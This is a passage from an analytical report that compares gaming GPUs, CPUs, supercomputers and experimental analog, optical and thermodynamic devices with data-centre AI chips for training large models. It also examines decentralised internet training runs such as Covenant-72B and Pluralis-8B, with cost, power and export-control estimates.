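The RTX 5090 is Nvidia's top gaming card, and Rubin is its newest data-centre GPU. The table uses Nvidia's specifications for both. The card's price comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. The Rubin price is a Morgan Stanley estimate reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*.

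| | RTX 5090 | Rubin GPU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 2.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s | 4.0 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 19x |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s | 1.75 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 42x |
| Memory | 32 GB | 288 GB | 9x |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 11x |
| Fastest link to other processors | 0.13 TB/s | 3 TB/s | 23x |
| Power | 575 W | about 2,500 W, including its share of the data centre | 4x |
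| Price | $5,000 | $55,000 | 11x |

The card does well on software because it runs the same Nvidia programming tools as Rubin. Its memory is also fast enough to keep up with its arithmetic. The card can do about 117 operations in 16-bit arithmetic for each byte its memory delivers, compared with about 208 for Rubin, so it is less likely than Rubin to run short of data from its own memory.

Part of the gap in arithmetic speed is Nvidia's choice. A processor multiplies matrices by adding up many products, and training usually keeps the running total in 32 bits so that rounding errors don't build up. *Rtx 5090 Peak BF16 Tensor TFLOPS*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, explains this way of adding. The RTX 5090 runs at half speed when it keeps 32-bit totals, but Nvidia's more expensive professional cards with the same chip don't have this limit.

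Memory size and interconnect are bigger problems, and each makes the other worse. The 6.5 terabytes for Llama 3 would fill at least 23 Rubin GPUs, about a third of one rack, but 203 gaming cards. When a developer splits one layer of a model among several cards, each card does only its share of the arithmetic but must still exchange results about as large as the whole layer's output. With ten times as many cards, each does a tenth as much work between exchanges, but the exchanges take about as long as before. A Rubin rack joins 72 GPUs at 3 TB/s each. Even the slower network between racks gives each GPU 0.45 TB/s, more than three times what a gaming card gets inside its own server. Cards that belong to many owners and communicate over the internet would have far slower links still.

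### A GPT-4-sized run on each

Finishing a training run of GPT-4's size (2 × 10^25 FLOP) in 100 days requires processors that together sustain 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The table assumes 16-bit arithmetic, with Rubin running at 30% of its peak speed, near the top of the range Denain and Wu assume for pretraining. Because the cards have slower links, the table shows them at both 30% and 15%.

The hardware prices include more than the processors. Morgan Stanley estimates that a complete Rubin rack costs $7.8 million, or $108,000 per GPU. The calculation adds $2,500 to the price of each gaming card for its share of a server and network, and 50% to its power use for the server, network and cooling. Both additions are rough assumptions.

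| | Rubin at 30% | RTX 5090 at 30% | RTX 5090 at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 1,900 | 37,000 | 74,000 |
| Hardware price | $210 million | $280 million | $550 million |
| Power | 5 MW | 32 MW | 64 MW |

A determined developer could therefore repeat GPT-4's training on gaming cards, but would spend 1.3 to 2.6 times as much on hardware and use 7 to 13 times as much power. The 1.3 figure depends heavily on the price of a Rubin rack. Zafar, in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*, reports a higher estimate from another investment bank. At that price, the Rubin total would rise to about $240 million, nearly eliminating the difference in hardware cost if the gaming cards ran at 30%.

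The developer would still own the hardware afterwards, so its price can be spread over four years of use. On that basis, 100 days cost about $14 million for the Rubin racks and $38 million for the cards at 15%. Wing's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) lists an American industrial electricity price of about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, electricity for the run would cost $1 million on Rubin and $14 million on the cards. Someone who already owned idle cards would pay only for the electricity, servers and network, but hardly anyone owns the 74,000 cards needed.

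Scaling up to Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP multiplies the chip counts and power by 25. That would take about 48,000 Rubin GPUs and 120 megawatts, which fits in a single large data centre, or 1.8 million cards at 15% and 1.6 gigawatts. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic widens the gap, because it speeds up Rubin much more than the cards.

### Stockpiling gaming cards to get round export controls

American export rules are much looser for gaming cards than for AI chips, so a country could in principle replace the AI chips it can't buy with a large stock of gaming cards. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, simulates how many cards Chinese buyers could accumulate by 2035. It uses technical literature and interviews with experts on distributed computing to estimate how well the cards would work.

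In the baseline scenario, the buyers import cards legally and try not to provoke stricter controls. In the second, investment is massive and the buyers keep access to most of the market. IAPS considers this implausible, because the United States would react, and uses it as an upper bound. In the third, better enforcement forces the buyers to smuggle some of the cards. A well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years, but better policy and enforcement could cut the number to about a third.

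At the time, a high-end gaming card cost less than a tenth as much as a data-centre GPU and offered three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. IAPS estimated that data-centre GPUs would be about three times as fast as gaming cards at training large models in 2025, and about five times as fast in 2035. At those speeds, a gaming card at a tenth of the price would still do two to three times as much training per dollar, not counting the cost of servers and power.

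IAPS concluded that the stockpile would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with the compute IAPS expected for GPT-5, but not to keep up with the frontier. Driver software, the shape of the cards and Nvidia's licence terms, which prohibit using the cards in data centres, would all cause problems, but IAPS thought a substantial engineering effort could overcome them.

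The main argument for the cards was that they did arithmetic more cheaply than AI chips, but prices have since changed enough to reverse it. In 2024, an H100 sold for roughly $30,000, while the RTX 4090 had a launch price of $1,599. The card cost about a nineteenth as much and did a sixth of the 16-bit arithmetic, so each operation cost about a third as much. An RTX 5090 now costs an eleventh as much as a Rubin GPU but does only a nineteenth of the 16-bit arithmetic, so each operation costs 1.7 times as much. In 8-bit arithmetic, each operation costs nearly four times as much. The previous generation of AI chips would also be cheaper per operation than the RTX 5090. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* puts the 72 GPUs of a Blackwell Ultra rack at about $2.5 million, or $35,000 each, which makes their 16-bit arithmetic about as cheap as Rubin's.

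Much of this is due to a shortage. The RTX 5090 cost $1,999 when it came out in January 2025. At that price it would still be 1.4 times cheaper per operation than Rubin, which is far less than the old advantage. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics cards had become 35% more expensive in three months. Yicai Global's *Consumer GPU Prices in China Jump Again as AI Boom Squeezes Supply* reports that the price of the RTX 5090 series in China rose about 70% to 34,000 yuan (about $5,000). It cites a wholesaler's salesperson, who said that memory makers now supply AI customers first. TSMC also makes the processors for both gaming cards and AI chips. The demand that makes AI chips scarce therefore makes gaming cards scarce too, so the cards are not an independent source of compute.

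The technical gap between gaming and data-centre chips has also widened quickly. From the RTX 3090 in 2020 to the RTX 5090 in 2025, Nvidia's top gaming card became 2.9 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic, while the company's data-centre GPUs became about eight times as fast. IAPS predicted that the gap would grow, but its estimate of a threefold difference in 2025 now looks low, since the difference in peak speed is twelvefold. The figures aren't fully comparable, because IAPS was estimating speed in actual training runs.

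Chinese developers now have better ways to get compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total compute, and can do as much 16-bit arithmetic as about 3 million RTX 5090s. C4ADS (2026) traces routes that were still active in September 2026, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. In December 2025, the American government announced that it would let Nvidia sell its H200, an older but still powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers.

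IAPS expected China's own AI chips to matter more than gaming cards. It forecast that a stockpile of the cards would provide at most about a fifth as much compute as Chinese-made chips, and that buyers would have little reason to use the cards if those chips and their software became good enough. By common estimates, Huawei's Ascend 910C does 16-bit arithmetic almost four times as fast as an RTX 5090 gaming card, whereas IAPS had expected Chinese chips only to equal gaming cards. In 2025, Huawei reported using 8,192 Ascend chips to train Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens. An estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about half of GPT-4's training compute.

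Supply is still a problem for Huawei. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, after leaks had given Huawei time to stockpile a year's worth. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, still rate the G7 countries and their partners as dominant over China in semiconductors.

Some Chinese data centres installed gaming cards. Workshops modified the RTX 4090D, a version for the Chinese market, to hold 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount. TechRadar's *Data centers in China are dumping rare 48GB Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* describes reports that operators later removed and sold these cards because renting them out would take three to five years to recover the investment. That fits IAPS's view of the cards as a short-term substitute, although the reports don't establish the sellers'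 motives.

### Ordinary processors and supercomputers

The central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose processor in every computer. It handles long sequences of varied instructions well, but has far fewer arithmetic units than a GPU. CSET's *AI Chips* estimated in 2020 that an AI chip could be up to a thousand times as efficient as a CPU on AI work.

The gap has since narrowed for the best CPUs because Intel has added matrix units to them. Each core can do 1,024 operations on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle, so a 128-core processor running at 2 gigahertz reaches about 2.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s in theory, slightly more than an RTX 5090. CSET's *A Growing Yard* found that export controls designed for AI chips already covered 13 of Intel's Xeon data-centre CPUs. But such a CPU costs more than a gaming card and has about half its memory bandwidth. At 15% of peak speed, the GPT-4-sized run would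 need about 59,000 of these CPUs.

A cleverer algorithm could suit CPUs better than plain matrix multiplication does. In 2019, Beidi Chen and colleagues at Rice University introduced SLIDE, which trains only the parts of a network that are likely to respond to a given input. It finds those parts without computing the rest by using locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts similar items into the same bucket. On a task with 670,000 possible product labels, a 44-core CPU running SLIDE trained a network 3.5 times as fast as Nvidia's V100, then a leading AI chip. A later version was up to seven times as fast.

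That task suited the method unusually well, because nearly all the network's computation went into choosing among the labels, and almost all the labels were irrelevant to any one product. Few developers have adopted the method for language models. Mixture-of-experts models save computation in a similar way, but they select large blocks of parameters at a time. GPUs can multiply these blocks efficiently, so AI chips have gained much of the same saving.

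Fugaku-LLM is probably the largest well-documented language model trained entirely on CPUs. Japanese universities, the research institute RIKEN and several companies released it in 2024. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 380 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. The team used 13,824 of the nearly 159,000 processors in Fugaku, a scientific supercomputer that was once the world's fastest.

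Fugaku has fast memory and an excellent interconnect, but little capacity for low-precision arithmetic. The processors the team used can together do about 1.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, the same as 47 Rubin GPUs. The whole machine can do less 16-bit arithmetic than eight Rubin racks, and would need about a year for the GPT-4-sized run at 30% of its peak speed. The team also had to adapt training programs written for GPUs.

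China's newest Sunway supercomputer has briefly handled much larger models. In a 2022 project called BaGuaLu, researchers used over 37 million of its processor cores to run training steps for a mixture-of-experts model with 14.5 trillion parameters, and reported that the system could hold one with 174 trillion. These were tests of speed and capacity, and the project did not produce a finished model of either size.

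Other scientific supercomputers can train bigger models because they contain AI chips. Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model that Swiss universities released in 2025, was trained on 15 trillion tokens using up to 4,096 Nvidia GPUs in the Swiss supercomputer Alps. This took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly a third of GPT-4's training compute. Governments that own such machines are another source of compute, but they depend on the same chips as everyone else.

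Engineers can rewire the circuits of a reprogrammable chip, or FPGA (field-programmable gate array), after it leaves the factory. This lets them give a network exactly the arithmetic and data paths it needs, which can save energy on small tasks. However, FPGAs run at much lower clock speeds than GPUs and fit far fewer arithmetic units, and each new design takes a lot of engineering work. The FPDeep project spread the training of image classifiers over clusters of FPGAs, the largest of which, VGG-19, has about 144 million parameters. Tian and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers of up to about 23 million parameters on one FPGA by compressing them heavily. Both networks are thousands of times smaller than leading language models.

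### Analog, optical, neuromorphic and thermodynamic devices

All the processors above use energy to move numbers between memory and arithmetic units as exact digital values. Some researchers want to save most of that energy by letting a physical process do the calculation. In 2021, *Transformative AI and Compute* predicted that such approaches would probably not affect AI progress within ten years because they were far less mature than digital processors, though they might compete on cost after that. Halfway through that period, the published demonstrations still support the forecast.

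Training is harder than inference on these devices, for reasons that most of them share. During inference the parameters stay fixed, and a trained network usually tolerates small errors. Training changes each parameter many thousands of times, often by tiny amounts. If a device can set a parameter to only 256 levels between −1 and 1, each step is about 0.008, and a correction of 0.0001 has no effect. An engineer can add up corrections in ordinary digital memory until they amount to a full step, but this brings back some of the data movement the device was supposed to avoid. The backward pass also needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, and small mismatches between the two passes can push training in the wrong direction.

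Analog in-memory chips store each parameter as the conductance of a memory cell, or how easily current flows through it. When the chip applies a voltage to a cell, the current equals the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. A grid of cells can therefore multiply a whole matrix by a list of numbers in one step, without moving the parameters. But the cells are noisy and wear out with repeated writing, and in many types the conductance changes more easily in one direction than in the other.

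In IBM's results, training lags far behind inference. In 2023, IBM researchers ran a speech-recognition network with 45 million parameters using five analog chips. In the best-known training experiment, Ambrogio and colleagues (2018) used up to 204,900 adjustable connections and simulated part of the circuit in software. They matched the accuracy of ordinary training on simple image tasks.

Optical processors encode numbers in the brightness or phase of light. The light passes through components that weaken, shift or combine the beams, which multiplies and adds the numbers as fast as the light travels. But light is hard to store, and converting signals between light and electronics takes time and energy. Training requires frequent conversion because it has to store intermediate results.

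In the largest demonstration of optical training, Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024) trained models with more than a billion parameters (*Optical training of large-scale Transformers*). Their device scattered light through a fixed random medium to perform very large multiplications by random numbers. They used it for direct feedback alignment, a training method that sends the final error to every layer through such multiplications instead of passing it back layer by layer.

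The optical part did only a small share of the work, though. Passing the error back takes about two of the six operations per parameter and token in ordinary training. Ordinary electronic chips still did the forward pass and calculated the changes to the parameters. Direct feedback alignment has also tended to give worse results for Transformers than ordinary training does. The experiment therefore shows that optics can help at that scale, but not that an optical machine could replace a GPU.

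Neuromorphic chips imitate the way neurons communicate. Each artificial neuron sends nothing until its inputs reach a threshold, then sends a brief pulse called a spike. Because only active neurons use much energy, these chips can be very efficient for occasional signals from cameras or microphones. A spike either happens or doesn't, so a small change in a parameter usually has no effect on the output, and standard training methods can't determine which way to adjust it. Researchers work around this by replacing the sudden threshold with a smooth curve during training, which is usually done on a GPU.

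Renner, Sheldon and colleagues (2024) ran the whole training procedure on Intel's neuromorphic chip Loihi. Their three-layer network learned to recognise small images of handwritten digits and clothing. Developers have trained much larger spiking models without neuromorphic hardware. SpikingBrain, a Chinese project from 2025, has a version with 76 billion parameters, which its developers trained on data-centre GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX.

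Thermodynamic devices use random electrical noise, which other chips have to suppress. Engineers set up a circuit so that some states have lower energy than others. Heat constantly pushes the circuit from state to state, and the circuit spends more time in the low-energy ones. Reading its state repeatedly gives random samples from a chosen probability distribution. Image generators and some other AI models need such samples. To train a thermodynamic device, developers must adjust the energies until the samples resemble the training data, and each adjustment requires many noisy samples.

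Physical thermodynamic computers are still tiny. Melanson and colleagues (2025) built one with eight connected circuits and used it to draw random samples and invert small matrices, but did not train a neural network. The company Extropic estimated in 2025 that its design could generate simple images of clothing using about one ten-thousandth of the energy a GPU needs. The estimate comes from simulating a future chip on a very easy task, and the model was also trained in simulation. No well-documented experiment has trained a language model on a thermodynamic device.

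### How cheaper hardware would affect demand

If one of these technologies succeeded, compute would probably become more plentiful rather than less important. A processor that did the same operations at a tenth of the price would let a developer with a fixed budget train with ten times as much compute. On Ho and colleagues' scale, that would make the model's time horizon about four times as long, so leading developers would have good reason to buy the new processors. Nvidia and TSMC might lose business to new suppliers, and rules that depend on tracking AI chips would have to cover more products.

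The field has already switched processors once. In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on two gaming cards, when many researchers still used CPUs. *Transformative AI and Compute* finds that the compute used in notable training runs doubled every 18 months before 2012 and about every 6 months afterwards. Cheaper arithmetic was only one cause, because AlexNet's success also persuaded companies to spend far more on training. Nvidia, which until then had mainly supplied gamers, later designed processors specifically for the new demand.

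## Pooling scattered hardware over the internet

Decentralised training would let a project use gaming cards and small clusters without buying them or moving them to one place. The owners connect their hardware over the public internet to train a single model. The largest well-documented run of this kind, Covenant-72B in March 2026, used about a thousandth as much compute as Grok 4. Slow connections kept early runs small, but researchers have since found ways to send far less data. Finding enough suitable hardware now looks like the harder problem.

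### Why ordinary training fails over home connections

In ordinary data parallelism, every machine holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of each batch of text. It calculates a gradient, which shows how each parameter should change to reduce the error on that part. The machines average their gradients before any of them takes the next step, so each must send and receive about one number per parameter at every step.

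Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long this would take for a model like DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. With batches of 63 million tokens, the run takes about 235,000 steps. At 32 bits per parameter, sent once and received once, each step moves

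2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 ≈ 4.3 × 10^13 bits

At 60 megabits per second, that takes a little over 8 days per step, or about 5,300 years for 235,000 steps, which Epoch AI rounds to 5,000. Adding machines would not help, because each would still have to exchange the same amount of data at every step. A model that synchronised within ten minutes over the same connection could have only about 600 million parameters.

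### Sending fewer and smaller updates

Machines can save most of this time by communicating less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, each machine trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The machines then average their total changes and continue from the result. Douillard and colleagues found that machines could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance.

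The updates can also be smaller. Using 8 or 4 bits per number instead of 32 cuts the data by a factor of 4 or 8. A machine can also send only the largest changes. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a reduction by a factor of 146. Each machine kept a record of what it had not sent and added most of it to the next update, so small changes in the same direction added up until they were sent.

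The table applies these savings to the 5,300 years. It counts only communication and assumes that the total number of training steps stays the same.

| Method | Time spent communicating |
|---|---|
| 32-bit gradients at every step | 5,300 years |
| 32-bit updates every 500 steps | 11 years |
| 4-bit updates every 500 steps | 16 months |
| Covenant-72B's compression, every 30 steps | 15 months |
| Covenant-72B's compression, every 500 steps | 27 days |

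The last row combines two methods at settings that the Covenant team did not use together. Machines can also avoid sitting idle for some of the remaining transfer time by sending one part of the model while they keep training the rest.

Communicating less often has a cost in quality. While the machines work alone, their copies drift apart, and averaging them gives a slightly worse result than training in step. The cost grows with the number of machines. According to Epoch AI, experiments by Charles and colleagues (2025) imply that going from one machine to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, so the run needs 1.5 times as much to reach the same performance. Eight machines are three doublings from one, and 10,000 are about 13.3 doublings. If each doubling keeps adding the same percentage, the penalty at 10,000 machines is

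1.5^(13.3 / 3) ≈ 6

By the same formula, training would take about 1.8x as much compute on 20 machines as in a single cluster, and 2.5x as much on 100. Ten thousand machines would do the work of about 1,700 in a single cluster. Doubling the number of machines would increase the useful compute by only 75%. The estimate for 10,000 machines extrapolates more than a thousandfold from a result for eight, and Epoch AI itself calls the extrapolation naive.

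The effect of compressing updates on a model's performance is harder to quantify. Epoch AI expects the loss to be modest, partly because INTELLECT-1, an early decentralised model, would score about as well on Epoch's capabilities index as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which took a similar amount of compute to train. This is weak evidence, because the Qwen model specialises in programming and the two developers used different data.

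### Splitting the model's layers between machines

DiLoCo does not reduce the memory each participant needs, because each must still hold a full copy of the model. Training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 takes about 10.7 terabytes at 16 bytes per parameter, the combined memory of 336 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each.

Pipeline parallelism gives each machine only a few of the model's layers. The first machine processes a piece of text and passes its results to the machine with the next layers, and this continues until the last layer. The corrections travel back along the same path. In 2023, Ryabinin and colleagues adapted this to unreliable machines with a method called SWARM, which sends work to whichever machines are available. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) points out that this becomes easier as models grow. A layer that is twice as wide sends twice as much data but does about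 four times as much arithmetic, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time communicating.

Home internet connections are still too slow for training a model across scattered machines without compression. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Pluralis Research trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model called Pluralis-8B. Without compression, each machine would have to pass on 4,096 × 5,120 numbers, or about 670 megabits, for a passage of 4,096 tokens. Sending them takes over three seconds at 200 megabits per second, while the arithmetic for a group of middle layers took about 0.28 seconds.

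Pluralis reduced this data about a hundredfold by limiting what the layers could change. Each token's 5,120 numbers could vary in only about 51 independent directions, so each machine sent about 51 numbers and the next one reconstructed all 5,120 exactly. The restriction gives the model less freedom, with 8.6 billion trainable parameters instead of the roughly 12 billion the same design would otherwise have.

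Several machines held copies of the same layers, and these copies had to stay similar. Every 20 steps, the machines averaged a different 5% of their parameters, so each parameter was averaged once every 400 steps. In a test with a model of about a billion parameters, the training loss matched that of a centrally trained reference model. In another test, training slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85% of the machines completed the averaging.

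### Generating attempts for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better than pretraining does. Much of the work is generating attempts at tasks, and a machine doing this sends back only text. It also has to download new versions of the model, which takes longer. A 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter is 64 gigabytes, which takes about 43 minutes to download at 200 megabits per second.

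Asynchronous reinforcement learning avoids this wait by letting machines generate attempts with a slightly outdated model, often 2 to 5 updates behind. The current model then trains partly on attempts it might no longer make. Epoch AI gives no compute penalty for this. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, a survey by Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), reports that in a related setting, where machines send late gradients, accuracy drops quickly once the delay exceeds a few steps.

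In 2025, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way with more than 800 machines. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. But the project started from QwQ-32B, a finished model from Alibaba, so the scattered machines did none of the pretraining. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster.

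### Three pretraining runs

The table compares three models trained from scratch on scattered machines. Training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The gap is Grok 4's training compute, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, divided by the model's.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | late 2024 | March 2026 | May to June 2026 |
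| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
| Training compute | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Gap to Grok 4 | 8,300x | 1,050x | 19,000x |
| Machines at one time | up to 14, each with 8 H100s | up to 20, each with at least 8 B200s | about 60 from outside and 44 from Pluralis, with one GPU each |
| Participants | approved in advance | anyone with the hardware | anyone with the hardware |

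Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with plain DiLoCo and 8-bit updates. The machines computed for about 38 minutes, or 100 steps, and then spent 7 to 8 minutes exchanging updates, so they were computing about 82% of the time. At 60 megabits per second, each exchange would have taken about 44 minutes, longer than the computing, so the method still depended on connections much faster than a typical home's. In tests by Lidin and colleagues, the model answered 33% of MMLU questions correctly. Guessing gives 25%, and Meta's Llama 2 7B, which took about 40% more compute to train, scored 42%.

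#### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B took eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and is a much better model. Participants coordinated through a blockchain called Bittensor, which rewarded them for useful work. A validator program checked a sample of their updates to see whether each one reduced the model's error. To catch participants who copied someone else's work, it also checked whether an update helped more on the data assigned to that participant than on other data.

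At least 70 peers took part over the whole run, and an average of 17 contributed to each round. Every peer needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 AI chips because training 72 billion parameters takes about 1.15 terabytes of memory, at 16 bytes per parameter. That fits on eight B200s but would fill 36 gaming cards. Covenant-72B shows that many owners can pool AI chips over the internet, but not that gaming cards can replace those chips.

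Lidin and colleagues report that each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the peers were computing 94.5% of the time. They report connection speeds of at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. These figures are inconsistent. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes. At the reported speeds, uploading one update and downloading 19 others would take about 12 minutes, leaving the peers computing only 62% of the time. The reported 70 seconds would make much more sense if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which would make them eight times faster. In that case, the peers had connections of up to 4 gigabits per second, far beyond what most homes have.

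The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above Llama 2 70B (65.6%) and K2, a model of similar size from the LLM360 project (65.5%). It scored lower than both on four of the other six tests, most of which measure common-sense reasoning. Training Llama 2 70B took about 1.8 times as much compute, and training K2 took about 1.15 times as much, so the scores are good for a model trained on scattered hardware.

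But Llama 2 came out in July 2023. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 3x a year, a central cluster should have been able to match Llama 2 by March 2026 with about a nineteenth of the compute. Covenant-72B was also trained on newer text, including some instruction data near the end. The comparison shows that the method works at this scale, but not how much it lowers quality. Lidin and colleagues agree that the comparison is not fully controlled.

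Using a lot of compute doesn't guarantee a good model. Nous Research's Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that approved participants trained over the internet, used about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP in its first run. It scored 24% on MMLU, no better than guessing. Its data and training method both differed from Covenant's, so comparing the two doesn't show what went wrong.

#### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis-8B comes closer to training on ordinary people's hardware. Over 40 days, 330 outside machines took part, most of them for only part of the run. They joined 669 times and left 607 times. When many left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps.

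Only 55% of the machines had RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming cards, though Avraham and colleagues describe them as predominantly consumer GPUs. The rest had professional workstation cards or the L40S, a data-centre card. By late June, gaming cards made up about 40% of the outside machines still connected. Every machine also needed at least 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of memory, so many were probably servers rather than home computers.

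Pluralis also contributed 44 machines of its own, which did all the averaging and ran the model's first and last layers. The machines running those layers accounted for 30% of the network's rated speed. The company capped the number of outside machines at about 60 because more copies of the same layers would have made the averaging less reliable.

The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Relative to rated speed, that is 63% of the throughput a centralized cluster of H100s achieved with a similar model. The network therefore did about as much work as 26 H100s in one place.

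The 63% measures speed, not the quality of the finished model. To check quality, Avraham and colleagues trained a reference model in a central cluster, and its loss was slightly lower. But they used the same compression for the reference and stopped it after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The comparison shows that unreliable machines did little harm, but not how much the compression hurt quality.

Growing such a network could be harder than one would expect from the volume of data. Once outside machines joined, the requests that machines use to find each other took about ten times as long. Bandwidth above the required minimum made no difference, but machines with longer connection delays did less work, partly because they tended to have slower cards. Luo and colleagues consider mixed hardware, unreliable connections and institutional firewalls unsolved problems at the scale needed. Epoch AI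 thinks careful engineering can overcome the first two. Pluralis-8B is evidence for that at about a hundred machines, far fewer than 10,000.

### How much hardware such networks could attract

Epoch AI concludes that frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible, though the improvements it works out in detail would not quite reach that scale. It estimates that smaller updates would allow a model eight times as large as INTELLECT-1. Training that model on proportionally more text would use 64 times as much compute. Overlapping communication with computation would allow another fourfold increase, for a total of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly less than GPT-4 took. Matching Grok 4 would take a further 30-fold increase from other methods.

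Epoch AI is more doubtful that anyone will assemble enough hardware. It finds that decentralised runs have grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20x a year, compared with 5x a year at the frontier. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. But the early growth started from almost nothing. *Unextractable Protocol Models* describes a 2021 volunteer project that took 22 days to finish a run that would have taken eight V100s over three months, which makes the volunteers' hardware equivalent to about 33 V100s.

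More recent growth seems slower. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 about 16 months earlier, which is roughly 5x a year. At that rate, decentralised training would grow about as fast as frontier training and never catch up. Epoch AI put the largest decentralised runs of December 2025 at up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Growth of 20x a year would require a run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP by October 2026, over twelve times as much as Covenant-72B. Pluralis-8B was smaller still, although Pluralis designed it to test difficult conditions rather than to set a record.

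A larger project could change this picture. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, claims that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model over ordinary 1-gigabit connections in July 2025, and says it has begun repeating the training in public. It calls this the largest decentralised model on record, but parameter count alone doesn't show how much compute a run used. For example, training 107 billion parameters on a billion tokens would take only about a hundredth of INTELLECT-1's compute.

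To estimate how large these networks could become, Epoch AI looks at two existing ones. Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulate how proteins move, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 2020, when many people joined to help with COVID-19 research. A hundred days at that speed would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as GPT-4's training run, if every operation were useful for training. With the extrapolated 6x penalty for 10,000 machines, it would be equivalent to only about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a central cluster.

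Bitcoin gives a much higher ceiling. Its miners have built equipment worth about $30 billion. That much money could buy an AI data centre of about a gigawatt, which could do a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Mining machines can do only the calculation that Bitcoin needs, so none of them could train a model. But people might invest a similar amount if a network paid them as well as Bitcoin has, though they would have to buy AI chips or gaming cards instead. Anthropic alone would spend $30 billion on compute in about nine months at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

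Epoch AI says these examples leave room for today's networks to grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold. It estimates that the Covenant network ran at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 1/300 the speed of a frontier data centre, but this estimate appears to be ten times too high. Under Lidin and colleagues' settings, each of 20 peers processed about 12 million tokens per round, so the whole network ran at about 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s. This lower speed also fits Epoch AI's 30-fold estimate, since Folding@home was about 30 times as fast as that. A frontier data centre would then be between 3,000 and 4,000 times as fast as the Covenant network.

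Epoch AI counts AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s worldwide, while the largest data centres each hold the equivalent of about 300,000. If a tenth of the world's AI chips were idle at any time, their combined capacity would be about five times that of the largest site. But most owners would have little reason to lend idle chips while chips are scarce. Short-term rental prices have risen since February 2026, which suggests that owners can easily rent them out instead.

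Recent runs give more direct evidence of the supply. The Covenant run averaged 24 active peers at a time, and the team had to lengthen its training schedule because participation was lower than planned. Pluralis turned away most requests to join, but over the whole run these requests came from only 612 internet addresses, with tens active on a typical day. Matching GPT-4's training compute in 100 days would take about 260 times the throughput of the Pluralis-8B network. Without much larger rewards, or a cause that attracts volunteers as COVID-19 research did, a network of that size seems unlikely in the next few years.

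### Training across several data centres

The largest developers can use the same methods under much easier conditions, because one company owns all the sites, which contain AI chips and have dedicated fibre-optic links. Microsoft, Google and others are connecting very large data centres so that one training run can use several of them, which is called multi-site training. A developer that can't get 10 gigawatts of power in one place could spread the run over ten sites of 1 gigawatt each.

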